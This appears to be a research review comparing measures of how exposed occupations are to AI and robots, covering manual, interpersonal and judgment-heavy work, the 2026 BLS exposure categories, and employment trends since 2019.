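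Occupations that scored higher on measures of physical automation tended to have lower exposure. Webb's robot score runs from 1 to 100, and each additional point is associated with a human-rated beta 0.0037 lower. An occupation scoring 90 would have a beta about 0.30 lower than an otherwise similar occupation scoring 10, a gap as large as the average beta. Routine manual work also had a strong negative association with beta, and Frey and Osborne's probability of computerization had a weaker one.

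AIOE had almost no association with the new scores after the regression controlled for the other measures. The researchers used the 2018 version of the index, and suggest that scoring the abilities an occupation requires gives a different picture than scoring its tasks. The two rankings could still be related, because the other measures may already account for what they have in common.

Together with wages, the earlier measures left between 28 and 40 percent of the variation unexplained. Eloundou and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had little information about how language models would develop, so part of the remainder may reflect new knowledge about what AI can do. Part may also come from noise in the ratings or from the new rules, and the regression can't separate these. Animal scientists moved especially far, from the second-lowest SML score of any occupation in 2018 to among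 the five most exposed according to human raters in 2023.

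## Do the low scores for manual, interpersonal and judgment-heavy work hold up?

The four studies agree about manual work much more than about interpersonal or judgment-heavy work.

| | SML | AIOE | Webb | "GPTs are GPTs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Low for massage therapists and plasterers | Very low, especially in construction | Low outside factories | Very low, especially in construction |
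| Interpersonal | Lowest for massage therapists, highest for concierges | High for psychologists and mediators | Low for teaching and managing | Low for face-to-face tasks, higher for negotiating contracts |
| Judgment-heavy | Low for animal scientists and archeologists | High for judges | Low for reasoning about new situations | High for animal scientists and mathematicians |

### Manual work

Seven of the 20 occupations with the lowest AIOE scores are also among the 34 in which "GPTs are GPTs" found no exposed task. Two unrelated lists of these lengths would share fewer than one occupation on average.

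The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIOE left out robots and the raters for "GPTs are GPTs" imagined a worker with a laptop. Both studies also take their job descriptions from O\*NET, so *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* warns against treating them as independent sources. It compared the two scores with O\*NET's ratings of hazards, dirty surroundings and repetitive or tightly controlled work in 754 occupations. Both scores tended to be lower where conditions were worse. After it accounted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the link was no longer clear for language-model exposure but remained for AIOE.

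Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to score how automatable work is in principle, whatever current AI can do. He started from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy, such as grasping a cup, and do well at what people find hard, such as chess. One explanation is that evolution had a very long time to perfect movement and perception, but little time to perfect mathematics. Schaal had three AI models rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors:

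- how much performance varies between people, since people vary little at skills that evolution has perfected
- how much data exists for training AI on the task
- how much the task depends on tacit knowledge
- how far the human brain still learns or processes the task more efficiently than a neural network

The index averages the four factors with equal weights. Its five lowest occupations are riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of heat-resistant furnace linings, and oil and gas roustabouts. Its scores correlate at 0.72 with those in "GPTs are GPTs", even though Schaal gave the models completely different instructions.

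Manual work therefore ranks low even when raters don't have to imagine a chatbot on a laptop. But this result partly restates Schaal's theory that movement and touch are hard for machines. The ratings also contain some plain errors. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated jobs with "technician" in the title as far more exposed than the other two did, which helped put pharmacy technicians among the five most exposed occupations.

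Data on what people use AI for give similar results. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to O\*NET work activities and calculated an "AI applicability" score for each occupation. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Chicago Fed working paper, lists these scores for 70 occupations. Interpreters and translators have the highest, at 0.49, while dishwashers score 0.02, roofers 0.01 and pile driver operators 0.00.

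Roofers score low because their work rarely comes up in Copilot conversations, not because Copilot fails at it. Their coverage, which reflects how much of the job appears in Copilot use, is 0.02, compared with 0.98 for interpreters. Copilot's completion rate is higher for roofers' activities, at 0.94 compared with 0.86. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the final scores depend not only on usage but also on an AI model's sorting of tasks into physical and non-physical.

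None of these scores measures what robots can do. Of the four original studies, only Webb's includes a separate robot score, and his patents predate the recent advances that Broady and colleagues review. Some robots can now do things that Frey and Osborne considered difficult for robots in 2013. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas can walk, grasp objects and recover when it drops one, using a single AI model without separate training for each task. A four-legged robot called ANYmal can track and return a shuttlecock in badminton. Three-dimensional vision lets robots pick up items in changing surroundings with less preparation.

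Broady and colleagues conclude that robots are catching up with humans in perception and manipulation. Most of their examples are demonstrations or research prototypes, which don't show what it would cost to have a robot repair a roof or clean a cluttered house. The low scores for manual work are well supported as a measure of its exposure to language models, but they largely don't measure its exposure to robots.

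### Interpersonal work

The studies disagree about interpersonal work largely because of how they score tasks. "GPTs are GPTs", for example, includes an instruction to choose E0 for tasks with a high degree of human interaction.

Usage data could in principle settle whether those E0 labels are right, but one of the best-known measures can't. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, calculated observed exposure from conversations with Claude, the AI model of their employer, Anthropic, and from software that calls on it. As Mouchel and colleagues explain, a task scores above zero only if it meets two conditions:

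1. it appears at least 100 times in the work-related usage data;
2. it has a score of at least 0.5 in "GPTs are GPTs", which means E1 or E2.

A task that meets both conditions gets a score between 0.5 and 1, depending on how often Claude does the work instead of helping a person do it. The second condition means that an E0 task always scores zero. For example, a counseling task that raters had labeled E0 would have an observed exposure of zero even if people used Claude for it heavily.

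Microsoft's score doesn't have this filter. Among interpersonal jobs, those that consist mostly of talking score high, with 0.47 for passenger attendants, 0.46 for sales representatives of services, 0.44 for customer service representatives and 0.37 for business teachers at colleges. Those that involve touching people score close to zero, with 0.01 for massage therapists, 0.02 for prosthodontists (dentists who replace teeth) and 0.03 for oral surgeons. The SML scores show a similar split.

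Microsoft matched Copilot conversations to general work activities, which many occupations share, so a tourist's question about a journey can raise the score of every occupation that involves giving travelers information. Passenger attendants can therefore score high without using Copilot themselves. BLS cautions that neither Microsoft's measure nor Anthropic's is based on direct observation of whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job.

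Mouchel and colleagues re-estimated exposure for the AI of 2026 by having seven openly available AI models label 18,796 tasks using the E0 to E3 classes. The models had to base their labels on an AI agent that can reason, plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software. They also had to divide each task into steps and label it by the step that takes up most of the time, so that a long meeting would not count as exposed just because it ends with a quick written summary.

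Many interpersonal tasks moved down to E0 compared with GPT-4's labels from 2023:

| Occupation | Task | 2023 label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Present cases to judges and juries | E2 | E0 |
| Compensation and benefits managers | Negotiate bargaining agreements | E2 | E0 |
| Phlebotomists | Explain blood collection to patients | E1 | E0 |
| Flight attendants | Announce delays | E1 | E0 |

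The exposure of general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, and that of court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. AI did not get worse between 2023 and 2026, but the new rubric rates tasks dominated by in-person requirements E0, and the models applied it strictly. One model rated neuropsychologists' counseling of patients and families E0 on the grounds that it needs physical presence and real-time interaction, but cited no evidence about AI counseling.

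Claude usage partly supports the new labels. Among tasks that GPT-4 labeled E1, usage was above the threshold for 29.6 percent of those that stayed E1 and 8.6 percent of those relabeled E0. This check isn't fully independent, because the researchers weighted the seven models' answers to fit the same usage data. There are also clear exceptions. For example, all seven models gave an E0 label to a statistical assistant's task of interviewing people and keeping track of their answers, but people use Claude for it, probably for the record-keeping.

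Whether the new index lowers overall exposure depends on the weight given to tasks that need added software. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks needing added software | 2023 labels | New index, fitted to Claude usage | New index, not fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 45.0 | 48.7 |

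Frey and Osborne treated reading emotions as a technical barrier in its own right, but it no longer seems to be the main obstacle to automating interpersonal work. Broady and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schlegel and colleagues in which several language models averaged about 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with about 56 percent for people. A written test can't show whether a grieving client would accept comfort from a machine.

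Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 workers about 171 computer-based tasks they knew well. Workers more often linked the less exposed tasks to emotional awareness, in-person contact and building relationships, and the more exposed ones to creativity, happiness and freedom. The exposure scores came from patents, so they may miss interpersonal work, as Webb's scores do.

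The low scores for interpersonal work hold up best where the job requires touch or physical presence, and poorly for conversation that can happen by phone or text.

### Judgment-heavy work

Animal scientists scored near the bottom on SML but near the top in the human ratings for "GPTs are GPTs", on both alpha and beta. Both the technology and the question had changed between the two studies. The SML rubric gave higher scores to tasks with plentiful data, while the later one was based on time saved. A small feeding trial, for example, might give too little data to train a system, but a language model could still speed up the background reading and the report.

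Other measures mostly rate research and analysis as highly exposed. Science is among the three most exposed of Schaal's ten job categories, and Microsoft scores historians at 0.48 and both mathematicians and political scientists at 0.39. In the re-estimated index, market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. A judge's task of reading pleadings and motions to establish the facts moved from E2 to E1, as did a lawyer's task of preparing briefs.

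*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* found that occupations that gave workers less say over their tasks and priorities tended to have lower exposure to language models. One likely reason is that jobs with more discretion also involve more reading and writing.

These scores don't separate making a decision from the reading and writing that go with it. AI may halve the time it takes to read pleadings or draft a brief, but a person still decides how to rule or what to argue. Schaal's ratings of tacit knowledge, which he takes to include intuition, wisdom and experience, come somewhat closer to measuring judgment. They suggest that better-paid workers rely more on tacit knowledge, yet better-paid jobs also tended to have higher overall exposure. Because the index averages four factors, the other three can outweigh a heavy need for judgment.

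Low scores for judgment-heavy work hold up poorly for the reading, analysis and writing that such jobs involve. The scores provide little evidence either way about the decisions themselves, because none of them measures how well AI makes decisions in new or ambiguous cases.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

On August 27, 2026, BLS published a classification that rates occupations' relative AI exposure as low, moderate, high or very high. It combines AIOE, "GPTs are GPTs", the usage measures from Anthropic and Microsoft, and a score by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the rubric from "GPTs are GPTs". BLS ranked occupations within each source, then took the median rank of the three theoretical measures and the median of the two usage measures. An algorithm used these two medians to sort the 831 occupations into groups.

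Three of the five sources depend on the same rubric, so combining them is less robust than combining five independent sources. "GPTs are GPTs" and Eisfeldt and colleagues apply the rubric directly, and Anthropic's measure uses it as a filter. Suppose AIOE puts a hypothetical counseling job at the 95th percentile and the other two theoretical measures put it at the 40th and 45th. The median of the three is the 45th percentile, and it would be the same if AIOE had put the job at the 60th.

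A low score generally means that current AI is poorly suited to a job's requirements and that language models have not been observed doing many of its tasks. Manual trades fit this description best. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, notes that plumbers rank near the bottom of several exposure rankings, though software could take over their paperwork and planning long before robots can do the physical work. By contrast, TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the "very high" category, including web developers and customer service representatives.

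BLS warns that the theoretical sources assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and that most of the sources leave out image and video generation. The categories are relative, and BLS says that "low" doesn't necessarily mean a job is safe from future technological change.

The categories are not employment forecasts either. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, but BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5 percent for the representatives and grow by nearly 4 percent for the developers.

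### Employment since 2019

Employment has weakened in some highly exposed groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records and found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, the fall was 1.6 percent without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare sector.

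However, low exposure has not reliably protected workers. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag divided occupations into fifths by AIOE score. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.94 percentage points in the least exposed fifth and by 0.30 points in the most exposed. Four other exposure measures gave broadly similar results. Workers in the two groups differ greatly in education and pay, so the gap may have little to do with AI. AI use at work may also be too limited so far to have a large effect. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes it as widespread but shallow.

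Broady and colleagues compared Microsoft's scores with employment and wages from 2019 to 2024:

| Microsoft score | Occupations | Change in employment | Change in average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 35 | −1.3% | +25% |
| Highest | 38 | +4.1% | +22% |

The period includes the pandemic, and ChatGPT appeared only towards its end, so these changes say little about AI's long-run effects.

Broady and colleagues also grouped occupations by Frey and Osborne's probability of computerization. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in low-risk ones. The low-risk average covers only 16 occupations and counts each equally. Without prosthodontists, whose employment grew by 55 percent, it would be about 5 percent. Slides from the Chicago Fed list the low-risk increase as 1.9 percent.

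Occupations with the same score can also fare very differently. Roofers and roofers' helpers both score 0.01 on Microsoft's measure, but from 2019 to 2024 employment rose by 5 percent among roofers and fell by 42 percent among their helpers.
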